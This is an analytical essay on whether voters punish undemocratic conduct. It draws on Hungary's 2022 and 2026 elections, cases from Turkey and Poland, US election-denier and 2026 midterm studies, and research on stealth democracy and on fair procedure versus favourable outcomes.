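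Other things helped Fidesz in 2022. Before the election, Orbán paid pensioners an extra month's pension, exempted people under 25 from income tax and froze some food and fuel prices. Russia's invasion of Ukraine let him campaign as the candidate of peace, and most voters heard little from the opposition, whose leader got five minutes on public television. Some poor villagers had less freedom to choose. Mares and Young found that in 2014, people in public-works jobs faced threats of dismissal if they did not vote for Fidesz.

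Of the three explanations for Fidesz's survival, the electoral rules best account for its two-thirds majorities in 2014 and 2018. The evidence suggests that its lead in votes came from both voters who saw nothing unfair and voters who saw unfairness but disliked the alternative more. Nobody has measured how large each group was.

### The election of April 2026

Péter Magyar had belonged to Fidesz's inner circle and was once married to Orbán's justice minister. He broke with the government in 2024 and took over Tisza, a small centre-right party. In the election of 12 April 2026, Tisza won 53.2 percent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 38.6 percent and 52 seats. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report by observers from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, gives these official results. Some sources give figures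 of about 55 and 37 percent, which come from the vote for constituency candidates. Fidesz's share of the list vote fell 15.5 points from its 54 percent in 2022.

Fidesz won 10 constituencies in 2026, down from 87 in 2022 (Szakacs, *Magyar’s parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count*, 2026). Turnout rose from 70.2 percent to 79.6 percent, the highest at any parliamentary election since 1990 in the Hungarian statistical office's series (KSH, *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary*, 2026).

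New voters alone probably could not have beaten Fidesz in 2026. In 2022, about 38 percent of registered voters supported it (54.1 percent of a 70.2 percent turnout). If it had kept all of those voters in 2026 and everyone else who turned out had opposed it, it would still have won about 48 percent of the vote and probably finished first. Its support fell to about 31 percent of registered voters, a net loss of roughly one supporter in five. Some of the lost supporters had died, but many must have stayed at home or switched parties.

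Fidesz had lost a similar proportion of its domestic votes between 2010 and 2014 but kept two thirds of the seats. In 2014 its opponents were divided and turnout fell. In 2026 almost all of its opponents voted for one party, and far more people turned out.

The defeat came despite very unequal conditions. Parliament had redrawn many constituencies again in 2024 and abolished limits on campaign spending in 2025. The main public television channel gave the government and Fidesz about 65 percent of its news airtime, and the coverage was mostly neutral or favourable. Tisza received 29 percent, mostly unfavourable.

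### Why Fidesz lost

Most accounts start with the economy. In an election report written with five other organisations, the Hungarian research institute Political Capital (2026) notes that most voters' living standards had fallen since autumn 2022. Hungary had the European Union's highest inflation from 2023, and health care, schools and railways deteriorated. In 2024 Hungarians learned that the president had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. This damaged Fidesz, which presented itself as the defender of families.

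Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, object that Fidesz had survived economic stagnation, corruption and poor services before. In their view, the new factor was that Hungarians no longer thought Orbán was certain to win. By June 2025, more of them expected a Tisza victory than a Fidesz one, and they considered Magyar the more competent potential prime minister. Fidesz again warned of war, but the share of people who felt threatened by war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026.

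The objection is only partly convincing, because the worst inflation and the pardon scandal came after the 2022 election. Still, a bad economy does not determine which alternative voters choose. Magyar was a conservative who told former Fidesz voters that the party had betrayed them, so they could leave it without voting for the left or admitting that they had been wrong. Several opposition parties also withdrew to avoid splitting the vote, and only five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990.

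*Breaking the Spell*, an analysis by the pro-democracy network D-Hub, attributes much of Tisza's success to local organising. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and Tisza had over 2,500 local groups. This let the party reach rural voters who mostly heard pro-government media. The number of votes the groups won is harder to estimate, since they may have grown fastest where Tisza was already popular. Comparing similar villages with and without a group would help.

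### Whether voters punished undemocratic acts

The most relevant motives are those of people who voted for Fidesz in 2022 and left it by 2026. Fidesz had already spent twelve years weakening courts, media and electoral rules when they voted for it in 2022, so something that changed afterwards probably made them leave. The obvious explanations are prices, the pardon scandal and Magyar himself. Tisza's campaign also concentrated on hospitals, trains and the cost of living.

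Voters may still have punished Fidesz partly for its undemocratic acts. The party committed new ones after 2022, such as creating a Sovereignty Protection Office that targeted critical journalists and campaign groups. Some voters may have reached a limit after many violations, as Yeung suggests people do. Magyar also promised "regime change", so people could have voted for Tisza out of anger about institutions as well as prices.

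Corruption is the hardest motive to classify. Orbán said after the election that reports about the wealth of businessmen close to Fidesz had probably contributed to his defeat. A voter can resent that wealth without caring about judicial independence. But these businessmen could grow rich more easily because Fidesz had chosen the prosecutors and auditors who might have stopped them. The European Union had also suspended billions of euros in funding over corruption and the rule of law, so backsliding cost Hungarians money even if they never thought about the courts.

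Direct punishment for undemocratic acts probably played a small part among former Fidesz voters, and the consequences of those acts probably played a larger one. Better evidence may come from *Probing Citizen Constraints on Democratic Decline*, for which Wunsch and Aytaç surveyed the same voters three times around the election to study how much they prioritise limits on leaders.

### Poland and Turkey

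Turkey is a clearer case of voters punishing a violation of democratic principles. In March 2019 the opposition candidate for mayor of Istanbul, Ekrem İmamoğlu, won by about 13,000 votes. The election board annulled the result after the governing party complained. İmamoğlu won the repeat election in June by about 800,000 votes, and the governing party's share fell from 48.6 to 45 percent. The annulment is the most likely cause of the swing because the city and the main candidates were the same, although some smaller candidates had withdrawn in İmamoğlu's favour. The violation was also obvious, and conservative voters could object to it without removing their party from national government.

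They had more to lose in the presidential election of May 2023. Erdoğan won the second round with 52 percent of the vote, even though inflation had passed 80 percent the previous autumn. This is evidence that rising prices alone do not explain Orbán's defeat. Erdoğan's opponent led an alliance of six parties with little in common, much like the one that lost to Orbán in 2022.

In Poland, President Duda won re-election in 2020 with 51 percent of the vote. In 2023, the allied Law and Justice party came first in the parliamentary election with 35 percent but lost its majority. It had never held the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution, and Wunsch and colleagues describe Polish elections as competitive throughout its rule. Because Poland uses proportional representation, three opposition groups could run separately and still win a majority of seats together. Under Hungary's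 rules, the same votes might have kept Law and Justice in power.

One of those groups was centre-right, which gave conservatives an alternative, as Magyar did in Hungary. In Frederiksen's English experiment, a third option did not increase defection, so the centre-right alternative may have mattered less than it appears. Prices had also risen sharply in Poland. In 2020 the constitutional court, which Law and Justice had filled with its own appointees, had banned almost all abortions, and many Poles saw from that ruling how control of a court could affect their own lives.

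### Tisza's own two-thirds majority

Tisza can now change the constitution as freely as Fidesz could, having won a similar share of the vote. Some of its first steps limited its own power. In May 2026 it ended the state of emergency that had let the government rule by decree, and in June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The government has promised a new constitution within 12 to 18 months, with public consultation and a referendum.

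More controversially, Tisza had replaced the president and reshaped the Constitutional Court and the judiciary within a hundred days. Its defenders can argue that Fidesz filled these institutions with loyalists and gave many of them long terms so that they would outlast an election defeat. For example, the elected members of the National Election Commission can stay until 2031. Such people can obstruct a government that voters chose if Tisza leaves them in place, but removing them sets a precedent for the next government with two thirds of the seats.

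Hispán warns that Hungary cannot restore democracy "by replacing one majoritarian practice with another" and recommends an electoral law that brings parties' shares of seats closer to their shares of the vote. Tisza has a reason to delay such a law, since the present one gave it 71 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote.

Tisza's supporters now face the choice that Fidesz's supporters faced after 2010. They may see changes to the courts as repairs because their own side is making them, and some of the changes may really be repairs. Repeating Ahlquist and colleagues' experiment with Tisza in power could help show how much of this is party loyalty. If Fidesz voters now object to one party rewriting the rules alone while Tisza voters call it fair, that would show a partisan double standard in both groups.

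## American elections from 2022 to 2026

Hungarians who left Fidesz over prices cast the same ballot as those who left over the courts, so their motives are hard to separate. The American midterm elections of November 2022 filled seats in Congress and many state offices halfway through the president's term. They allow a closer comparison because some Republican candidates denied that Joe Biden had won the 2020 presidential election, while other Republicans on the same ballots did not.

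### The cost of denying the 2020 result

Malzahn and Hall (2024), in *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms*, compared election-denying Republicans with other Republicans in races for US senator, governor, state attorney general and secretary of state, the official who runs elections in most states. They combined lists of election deniers from the pro-democracy group States United, the news site FiveThirtyEight and *The Washington Post* so that they would not have to judge candidates themselves. They counted the 52 candidates who appeared on at least one list, for instance for calling Trump the rightful winner of the 2020 election or going to court to overturn the result.

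Republicans win a larger share of the vote in Wyoming than in Oregon whatever they say about 2020, so comparing the average vote shares of deniers and other Republicans would be misleading. But in 20 states, deniers and other Republicans ran for different offices on the same ballot. Suppose the candidate for attorney general in one of these states accepts the 2020 result and wins 52 percent of the vote, while the candidate for secretary of state denies it and wins 49. The same people voted in both races, so the three-point gap cannot come from how Republican the state is. Using comparisons like this, Malzahn and Hall estimated that deniers ran 3.2 points behind other Republicans. Their estimate ranged from 2.0 to 4.5 points when they used the lists separately or included more states by adjusting for the 2020 presidential vote.

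A loss of 3.2 points turns a winning share of 53 percent into a narrow defeat, and the winner had less than 53 percent in 20 of the statewide races. But if an ordinary Republican would have won 50 percent, a loss of that size means that only about one in sixteen of those supporters abandoned the election denier.

The gap may not come entirely from voters punishing candidates for denying the result. Deniers may also have been less experienced or more extreme than other Republicans. None of the ten deniers running for secretary of state already held the office, for example, and incumbents usually do better than newcomers. But the comparison misses any votes that all Republicans lost because people associated the party with Trump's claims. The party's true loss from election denial could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.2 points per denier.

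States United's *Election Denier Penalty* reaches a similar figure by comparing 2022 with 2018, before there were any election deniers. Republicans did much better in 2022 than in 2018 where no denier ran, but about the same where one did. If both sets of races would otherwise have followed the same trend, deniers did 3.7 points worse because they denied the result. The estimate falls to 2.3 points after adjustments for incumbency, abortion measures on the ballot and several other differences. States United calculates that this penalty lost deniers five to seven races. This is only partly independent support for Malzahn and Hall, since both studies cover the same elections and one of Malzahn and Hall's lists came from States United.

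States United found no effect on turnout and infers that most of the loss came from people who voted for the Democrat instead. That is plausible, but turnout would also stay the same if some Republicans stayed home and a similar number of additional Democrats voted.

### Why House Republicans escaped

In races for the US House of Representatives, Malzahn and Hall estimated a gap of zero between deniers and other Republicans, with a confidence interval extending to a loss of only 0.6 points for deniers. Each district elects only one member, so they could not compare candidates on the same ballot and instead adjusted for the district's presidential vote. They also discuss Bartels and Carnes (2023), who found that election-denying Republican incumbents in the House won larger shares of the vote than their colleagues.

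The offices may explain part of the difference. A secretary of state who denies the results of one election could refuse to accept the results of the next, whereas a single House member has much less power over elections. Voters also give up less by rejecting one statewide candidate. A Republican who distrusts the party's candidate for secretary of state can vote for the Democrat and still help elect a Republican governor.

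House districts are also more one-sided than states, and a safe Republican district has fewer of the nearly undecided voters who defect in Graham and Svolik's model. The primary can matter more there than the general election, and in some primaries accepting the 2020 result was riskier than denying it. Malzahn and Hall mention Tom Rice, a South Carolina representative who lost his primary to an opponent who fully denied the result, and three other House Republicans who retired rather than face a likely challenge of that kind. But Malzahn and Hall could not confirm that deniers had a general advantage in primaries, since their estimated gain for state offices was 1.9 points with a standard error of 3.1, far too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

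Incumbency alone does not explain why the two House studies differ, because in Malzahn and Hall's House data incumbent deniers seem to have done worse than newcomers who were deniers. The definition of a denier may matter more. Bartels and Carnes identified deniers by their votes in Congress, and about two thirds of House Republicans had voted in January 2021 to reject some of Biden's electoral votes. Their deniers could therefore include many conventional members with secure seats, whom Malzahn and Hall would count only if they had also denied the result in public. In both studies, House members had little to fear from general-election voters.

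### The presidential election of 2024

Trump, who had tried to overturn his 2020 defeat, won the presidency again in November 2024, against Vice President Kamala Harris. In the television networks' exit poll, about a third of voters named the state of democracy as their most important issue, and about eight in ten of those voted for Harris. Many Trump voters also worried about democracy. About three quarters of all voters in the same poll said American democracy was under threat, and they split almost evenly between Harris and Trump.

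Harris's and Trump's supporters saw different threats to democracy. Harris's supporters could point to Trump's conduct after the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol. Many of Trump's supporters believed that Democrats had stolen that election, or that prosecutors had charged him with crimes to keep him from returning to office, so they could vote for him and think they were defending democracy. Other Trump voters presumably disliked what he had done but cared more about prices or immigration. The exit poll cannot show how many belonged to each group.

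Malzahn and Hall's comparison also cannot show whether Trump lost votes in 2024 because of his conduct in 2020, since no other Republican was running for president on the same ballot. He may have lost several points for it and still won.

### The Republican defeat of November 2026

Before the midterms of 3 November 2026, Republicans held the Senate by 53 seats to 47 and the House by 218 to 214 (Stanton, *Who will win the midterms?*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers. By 22 November, with four House races undecided, they had at least 258 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 44, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (ABC News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026).

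With more than 116 million votes counted in the 2026 midterms, Democrats led the national House vote by 13.5 points, the largest margin for either party since 1974 (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026). The lead grew slightly as counting continued. Democrats had won by 8.6 points in 2018, the previous midterm under Trump. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, cites forecasters who thought a lead of about four points would be enough to win half the House seats under the new district maps.

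Trump had suggested before the midterm that he might call an unfavourable result rigged, but he accepted the defeat at once, and losing candidates generally conceded too. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), the political scientist Frances Lee describes this as a sign that politicians are again willing to admit defeat. The size of the defeat probably helped, because few results were close enough to dispute.

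### Switching, staying at home and turning out

A party can lose heavily without many of its supporters changing sides. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports figures from a survey of people who voted in 2026:

- Of those who had voted for Trump in 2024, 91 percent voted for a Republican House candidate and 7 percent for a Democrat.
- Of those who had voted for Harris, 97 percent voted for a Democrat and 2 percent for a Republican.
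- Those who had not voted in 2024 favoured Democrats by 71 percent to 25.

Trump had won in 2024 by 1.5 points, counting only votes for the two main candidates. The people who voted in 2026, however, had favoured Harris by about five points. If about one voter in ten had not voted in 2024, these figures give a rough breakdown of how the Democratic lead arose:

| Voters included | Democratic lead, in points |
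|---|---|
| Everyone who voted in 2024, voting as they did then | −1.5 |
| Only those who voted again in 2026, voting as they did in 2024 | 5.0 |
| The same people, voting as they did in 2026 | 10.0 |
| Everyone who voted in 2026 | 13.6 |

The last figure is close to the actual result, so the assumption about new voters is probably about right. Of the total shift of about 15 points, 6.5 came from Harris's voters returning at a higher rate than Trump's, 5 from people who changed sides and 3.6 from people who had not voted in 2024. If 75 percent of Harris's voters returned, for example, about 66 percent of Trump's did.

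If no voters had switched sides, Democrats would still have led by about nine points and very probably won the House, so the Republican defeat there is weak evidence that Trump's own supporters turned against him. The Senate results are somewhat stronger evidence, because Democrats won seats in Kansas and South Carolina, which Trump had carried easily, and turnout alone is very unlikely to have produced those wins.

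Some Trump voters may also have withdrawn their support by staying at home in protest. But turnout always falls between a presidential election and a midterm, and some people vote only when Trump is on the ballot. The breakdown also relies on people's memories of how they voted. A disappointed Trump voter who now claims to have backed Harris would be counted as a loyal Democrat, so the true number of switchers could be higher.

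Even so, only 7 percent of Trump voters switched in 2026, about half the share of partisans who defected over a single undemocratic position in Graham and Svolik's experiment. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the Trump voters could also have switched because of rising prices or a war.

A change in how a demographic group votes does not show how many of its members switched parties. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about seven in ten voters under 30 said they had supported a Democrat for the House, although this age group had split roughly evenly between Trump and Harris in 2024. Some young voters must have switched, but the two surveys questioned different people, and the second excludes young Trump supporters who did not vote in 2026. Voters under 30 also made up only about a tenth of the electorate.

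### Two readings of the result

Enos (2026) argues in *Americans Rejected Authoritarianism, Democrats Should Govern Like It* that voters turned against Republicans because of Trump's authoritarian conduct. His main evidence is that Democrats won a much larger share of the vote in 2026 than nearly every published forecast based on the economy had predicted. These forecasts use past elections to estimate how the president's party does under conditions such as fast or slow income growth, then apply that relationship to current conditions. Enos infers that voters were reacting to something other than the economy. Polls suggest to him that it was Trump's authoritarian conduct, because democracy, corruption and immigration enforcement ranked near the top of voters' concerns.

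Enos also points to Trump's approval rating. It was lower than the economy alone would predict, and it had been falling almost since the start of his term, before his tariffs and the war with Iran pushed up inflation.

Brechenmacher (2026) argues in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health* that voters were reacting mainly to prices and the economy. Anger about corruption also drove people away from Trump, but Brechenmacher doesn't think the result shows Americans of both parties uniting to defend democratic norms. In this account, the administration's corruption and abuse of power hurt it because they coincided with high fuel prices and a war that divided Trump's supporters. A future president who weakens democracy in a good economy might not face the same reaction.

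The disagreement leads to different advice. Enos wants Democrats to use their new majorities to confront Trump's authoritarianism, while Brechenmacher warns against assuming that another such combination of failures will protect democracy.

### What a forecast error can contain

Suppose an economic forecast gives Democrats a lead of 6 points and they win by 14. The 8-point error reflects every influence on the election that the forecast left out or measured badly. Authoritarian conduct may be one of them, but so may the war, cuts to health programmes and the quality of the candidates. For example, Yglesias (2026) argues in *What I got wrong about the midterms* that moving towards the centre on cultural issues helped Democrats win the Senate.

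Part of the error may be economic, because a forecast based on average income growth can miss how much rising fuel and food prices hurt people with little money to spare. Sanders, Lodhi and Thomson-DeVeaux (2026), in *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump*, report that most voters said inflation had caused their family at least moderate hardship over the past year. Voters with household incomes below $50,000 also moved away from the Republicans. Higher prices would affect poorer voters more than others, which is not obviously true of authoritarian conduct.

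Midterm forecasts are also often wrong because there are so few past midterms to learn from. Before the 2022 midterm, American households had lost more purchasing power than before any other midterm since 1950, yet the Democrats, who held the presidency, lost fewer than ten House seats. Commentators usually attribute the small loss to the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, or to Trump's prominent role in the campaign. They could not have determined which of these mattered from the economic forecast alone, and the same is true for 2026.

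Forecasts that did not depend on the economy provide a better test. Polls record how people intend to vote, regardless of their reasons, so anger about authoritarian conduct should already show up in them. Polls in the last three weeks had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, but they won by about 14. Morris attributes most of this error to turnout. The pollsters reached a politically representative group of people but misjudged which of them would vote. Democrats led by 15 points among respondents who said they would definitely vote.

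Forecasts based on the president's approval rating also missed, as Enos acknowledges. In September, Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) used approval, polls and the history of midterms to predict a gain of 25 to 30 seats, well short of the actual 44. This is a problem for Enos's argument, because people who object to authoritarian conduct presumably say they disapprove of the president, so a forecast that includes approval has already counted them. Something besides the number of people who disapproved of Trump must have helped the Democrats. Enos suggests it was turnout, which fits Morris's findings.

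His argument then depends on why Democrats turned out in such numbers. Authoritarian conduct could plausibly have made people who already disapproved of Trump angrier and more determined to vote. But high prices and the war could have done the same, and the party out of power usually has more motivated supporters in a midterm anyway. The forecasts provide no way to distinguish between these explanations.

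Lee, by contrast, thinks the seat totals need little special explanation. Republicans lost about as many House seats as a president's party usually loses when the president's approval rating is in the middle to upper 30s. But she considers the swing in votes unusually large for such a polarized period. A large swing in votes can produce an ordinary loss of seats because the same lead in votes wins fewer seats when the district maps favour the other party.

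Trump's approval began to fall before inflation rose, so later price rises cannot have caused that early fall. It is therefore stronger evidence for Enos than the forecasts are. But presidents often lose popularity in their first year, and many of Trump's controversial early actions were not attacks on democracy.

### What voters said about their reasons

In the AP Voter Poll, most voters chose either the economy or the state of democracy as the country's most important issue. About four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump, just under two in ten to express support for him, and roughly four in ten said he was not a factor. Votes against Trump could reflect either concern, since people may have opposed him because of fuel prices or because of his treatment of the courts.

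Enos plays down the economy's first place in most polls because voters name it in nearly every election, and in 2026 they named it less often than one would expect from current conditions. He attributes this shortfall to worries about corruption and democracy, though the war could also have contributed.

A more basic weakness of these national figures is that Trump voters who switched to the Democrats made up only about 3 percent of the electorate, so their reasons barely affect the totals. Most people who chose democracy as the top issue may have been loyal Democrats who would have voted the same way anyway. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes Democratic voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. To learn why people switched, researchers would need to look at the switchers' answers separately.

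Roughly seven in ten voters said that Congress was not doing enough to check the presidency, while Democrats won about 57 percent of the vote. Even if every Democratic voter gave that answer, about three in ten Republican voters, or 13 percent of the electorate, must have given it too. They wanted Congress to restrain Trump more but voted for the party less likely to do it. Similarly, most supporters of California's partisan map said they preferred an independent commission.

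Sanders and colleagues report that moderates overwhelmingly gave the same answer about Congress, and that many voted for Democrats and helped decide several Senate races. This is the best sign that concern about presidential power reached voters outside the Democratic base. It does not show that the concern changed their votes, because these moderates may have been just as unhappy about prices.

### When both explanations are true

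The effects of prices and authoritarian conduct on voters may have depended on each other. For example, a voter might have valued a Republican victory at 5 points in 2024, mostly because of the party's economic promises, and subtracted 3 points for Trump's attacks on democratic rules. That voter would still have supported the Republicans. If rising prices and the war had reduced the 5 points to 2 by 2026, the same 3-point penalty would have been enough to make the voter leave.

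This voter would have stayed if either prices had not risen or Trump had respected democratic rules. Brechenmacher and Enos could therefore each truthfully say that their preferred cause had decided the vote, and there is no single correct way to divide the swing between the two causes. A bad economy, like a less polarized race, makes it easier for voters to act on democratic principles.

The penalty may also have risen. Brechenmacher notes that in his second term Trump dismissed seventeen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government departments, and that his administration tried to prosecute political opponents. But many 2024 Trump voters had already accepted his attempt to overturn an election, so prices and the war probably changed more of their minds than these newer acts did. Brechenmacher's account therefore seems closer to the truth for people who switched. Enos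 may be right about some of the Democrats who turned out, but unlike the switchers, they had no loyalty to Trump to overcome.

*Trump's authoritarianism caused the Democratic tsunami* (Beauchamp, 2026) argues that Trump could start an unpopular war and impose costly tariffs because his advisers deferred to him and his administration ignored legal limits. On this view, voters who reacted only to petrol prices were punishing a consequence of authoritarian government, whether or not they recognised it as one. Corruption seems to have hurt Fidesz in Hungary in a similar way. But democratic governments also start wars and raise tariffs, so the argument depends on showing that a more constrained president would have acted differently.

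A comparison like Malzahn and Hall's could help settle the dispute. Researchers could look for Republicans on the same ballot in 2026 who differed in how openly they defended Trump's use of power. Prices and the war would have hurt all of them, so any gap in their results would be harder to blame on the economy. But researchers may not find enough candidates to compare. As Beauchamp points out, Trump's control over the party kept Republicans from running against him in any serious way.

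## Stealth democracy and indifference to how decisions are made

The voters in the previous sections put up with undemocratic acts because they wanted their own side or policies to win. Other citizens care less about who wins, but they might also accept weaker democratic control because they would rather not be involved in politics at all.

### The wish to be left alone

In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse studied what kind of government Americans want. They held eight focus groups around the country in 1997 and had Gallup run a national survey in spring 1998. They came to think that most people want neither to make political decisions nor to give much advice to those who do. Many politicians and commentators had assumed the opposite, that Americans wanted more power for ordinary people.

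Hibbing and Theiss-Morse named this preference after stealth bombers, which are known to exist but seldom show up on radar. In a stealth democracy, elections and other means of holding leaders to account exist, but citizens don't have to use them or even watch what the government is doing. They can step in on the rare occasions when something bothers them. People, they write, "want responsiveness and accountability to be unnecessary".

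On this account, people dislike taking part in politics, but they dislike decision-makers who profit at their expense even more. That would explain why they often support referendums, term limits and other restraints on politicians. If they could be sure that officials would not serve themselves, they would happily leave the work to others.

Four statements in the survey became the standard index of stealth attitudes. *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) reports that 86 percent of respondents thought elected officials should stop talking and take action, and 60 percent thought compromise was really selling out one's principles. The Wilson Center's *Stealth Democracy*, an account of a discussion of the book, gives 80 percent for the first statement. Nearly a third of respondents agreed that government would run better if successful business people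 made the decisions, and about as many said the same of unelected, independent experts. Almost half agreed with at least one of the last two statements.

One woman in the focus groups had gone to city council meetings when a college class required it, but then stopped: "Wheel of Fortune is on. I'm comfortable. It's cold out."

Theiss-Morse attributes the dislike of debate partly to a mistaken belief that most Americans agree. In the survey, 80 percent of respondents believed that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, yet only 6.5 percent named crime, the most common answer. Someone who thinks everyone wants the same things will see little reason for politicians to argue, and will suspect that special interests are behind the arguments. Governing then looks like a management job that any competent and honest person could do.

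Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also point to the months after the September 2001 attacks. Power moved towards the president and the military, citizens had no more say than before, and approval of government rose to levels not seen in forty years. This is weak evidence, because people often rally behind their government after an attack, and they themselves consider that the main cause of the rise. They call their overall case "suggestive, not conclusive".

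They also do not recommend giving people what they want. They think people are wrong to believe that the common good is obvious once selfishness is removed, because honest people disagree about how to reach even the goals they share.

### Apathy or disillusionment

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think people take part in politics only to keep politicians honest, so they expect people to withdraw if politics seemed less corrupt. Their critics expect people to take part more in that case, because they think corruption puts people off.

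In *Who Wants To Deliberate*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) asked 404 Americans in September 2008 whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence on politics, and then asked the same question about more influence. Sixty-two percent said that less such influence would make them more interested. Only 8 percent gave the answers the stealth democracy account predicts, and the other 30 percent gave the same answer to both questions.

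The eight-to-one ratio probably exaggerates the gap, because respondents had no option to say that corruption made no difference to them, and saying they would take part if politics were cleaner reflects well on them. But the desire to look good would have to be very strong to reverse a gap that large.

Neblo and colleagues also doubted the index. Agreeing with any of its four statements counts as a stealth attitude, so people who tend to agree with whatever they hear will score high. In a 2006 survey, the researchers added an option to neither agree nor disagree and wrote a roughly opposite version of each statement.

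| Original statement | Agreed | Opposing statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials should stop talking and act | 66% | Officials should debate thoroughly before major changes | 92% |
| Compromise is selling out one's principles | 43% | Willingness to compromise is important in a diverse country | 83% |
| Government would run better if business people decided | 18% | Running a government differs in important ways from managing a business | 73% |
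| Government would run better if independent experts decided | 13% | The people and their representatives should have the final say | 80% |

At least 58 percent of respondents must have agreed both that officials should stop talking and that they should debate thoroughly. A person can reasonably hold both views by valuing debate and thinking that much of what politicians do is not debate. When a neutral option was available, some respondents still supported handing decisions to business people or experts, but support was well below the 1998 survey's level of nearly a third for each. In follow-up interviews, many people who liked the idea of business people making decisions meant that business people would make good candidates for office. Almost none of them liked the idea of oil executives writing energy policy.

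The researchers then made a real offer, inviting citizens in 13 congressional districts in 2006 to discuss immigration online with their own member of the House. Sixty-five percent agreed in principle, and 34 percent of those given a date turned up, so roughly one person in five would have attended if everyone who agreed had been given a date. People with stronger stealth attitudes were more willing to take part, as were people who trusted the government more. The stealth account predicts the opposite in both cases. When the host was an immigration expert instead of a member of Congress, stealth attitudes made no difference to people's willingness.

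Neblo and colleagues conclude that people prefer stealth democracy to the politics they have, but would rather have representatives who debate honestly and consult them.

I find this convincing about the index but less so about the invitation. Theiss-Morse says people want officials to take them very seriously if they ever ask for something, and a personal invitation from a member of Congress comes close to that. An hour online is also a small commitment, and the sample came from a panel of people who regularly answer surveys. Someone could enjoy the session and still not want to follow politics for the rest of the year. Repeating the invitation every month would be a better test.

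In the other 2006 survey, people with little interest in such sessions most often said they did not know enough (42 percent). Thirty-one percent said they were too busy, and 29 percent said they disliked conflict. Only 4 percent said that everyone already knew what to do, which is evidence against the idea that people avoid politics because they think the answers are obvious.

*Who Do the People Want to Govern?*, a later work by Hibbing, Theiss-Morse and colleagues, criticizes theories of how people want decisions made for rarely going beyond the assumption that people would prefer to rule themselves. In 2002, Theiss-Morse had described an alternative to self-rule, in which decisions are made by an official who understands ordinary people from living among them, who gains nothing from the job and who needs no instructions. Wanting such an official differs from wanting a technocrat, because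 an expert on pensions may know very little about living on one.

### Fair procedure against a favourable result

Surveys about how government should work can't show how much people care about procedure when they also care about the result. Swedish researchers therefore varied the procedure and the result separately in 27 experiments, mostly with high school students. In a typical experiment, people first said whether they wanted to ban religious symbols in local schools. They then read that a referendum, the elected council or expert administrators had decided for or against a ban. Finally, they rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, both on seven-point scales.

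In an experiment with 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station, people rated a decision by referendum 1.7 points fairer than one by expert administrators. Each extra point of fairness went with 0.38 of a point more acceptance, so the gain in fairness would be expected to raise acceptance by about 0.65 points, close to the referendum's total effect of 0.6. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 2.4 points. Less than a fifth of that came from winners judging the process fairer, and the rest came directly from liking the result.

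The table gives simple averages of the effects on acceptance, in points on the seven-point scale. The last row shows a 28th experiment, about a local ban on begging, with a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults.

| What varied | Effect of procedure | Effect of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct vote instead of experts or representatives (15 experiments) | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Two versions of the same procedure (12 experiments) | 0.1 | 1.9 |
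| Referendum instead of elected council (begging ban) | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The researchers describe the effect of the result as about twice that of procedure. In the first 15 experiments, however, two to one is the smallest ratio, and the average effect of the result is nearly six times that of procedure.

People did care how decisions were made, though. In the eight experiments that compared a direct vote with a decision by experts, the vote raised perceived fairness by 1.4 points on average, almost as much as a favourable result did (1.5). But their views of the procedure did little to help them accept losing.

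Some of the experiments involved real decisions. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 and had each class either donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. In the three experiments that compared a direct vote with other procedures, getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Among students who only imagined the same choice, the difference was more than 3 points. The imagined versions had few participants, but people who actually lose to their classmates seem to mind less than they expect to. The type of procedure still made little difference to acceptance.

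These results conflict with Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's claim that many people have vague preferences about policy and very clear ones about process. Part of the conflict arises because the researchers chose issues on which people had a view and asked for it first, so everyone had something to win or lose. People have no preferred result on the many matters they never think about, so a favourable result can't outweigh procedure on those matters. An online experiment before a 2011 state election in Germany fits this explanation. How a decision was made did not affect acceptance in general, but people wanted more direct control when their core interests were at stake.

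Most of the Swedish experiments also left out whether the decision-maker is biased or self-serving, which is the feature of procedure that matters most in the stealth account. In one that came close to including it, classes voted on the money, and the experimenter then made some of them vote again to favour the losing option. Fair treatment raised acceptance by 0.8 points, the largest effect in any of the 12 experiments on versions of the same procedure, compared with 1.5 points for getting the preferred result. Theiss-Morse describes a related experiment in which people who had stated their wishes to a self-interested decision-maker were angrier about the outcome than people who had no chance to speak.

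The Swedish results give little sign that people prefer experts to politicians. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely affected acceptance. The Gothenburg travellers rated a referendum 1.7 points fairer than a decision by experts but only 0.6 points fairer than one by the council, which implies that they saw the council's decision as fairer than the experts'. Teachers saw no such difference. But a ban on religious symbols is a question of values, and people might well prefer experts to set interest rates or approve medicines.

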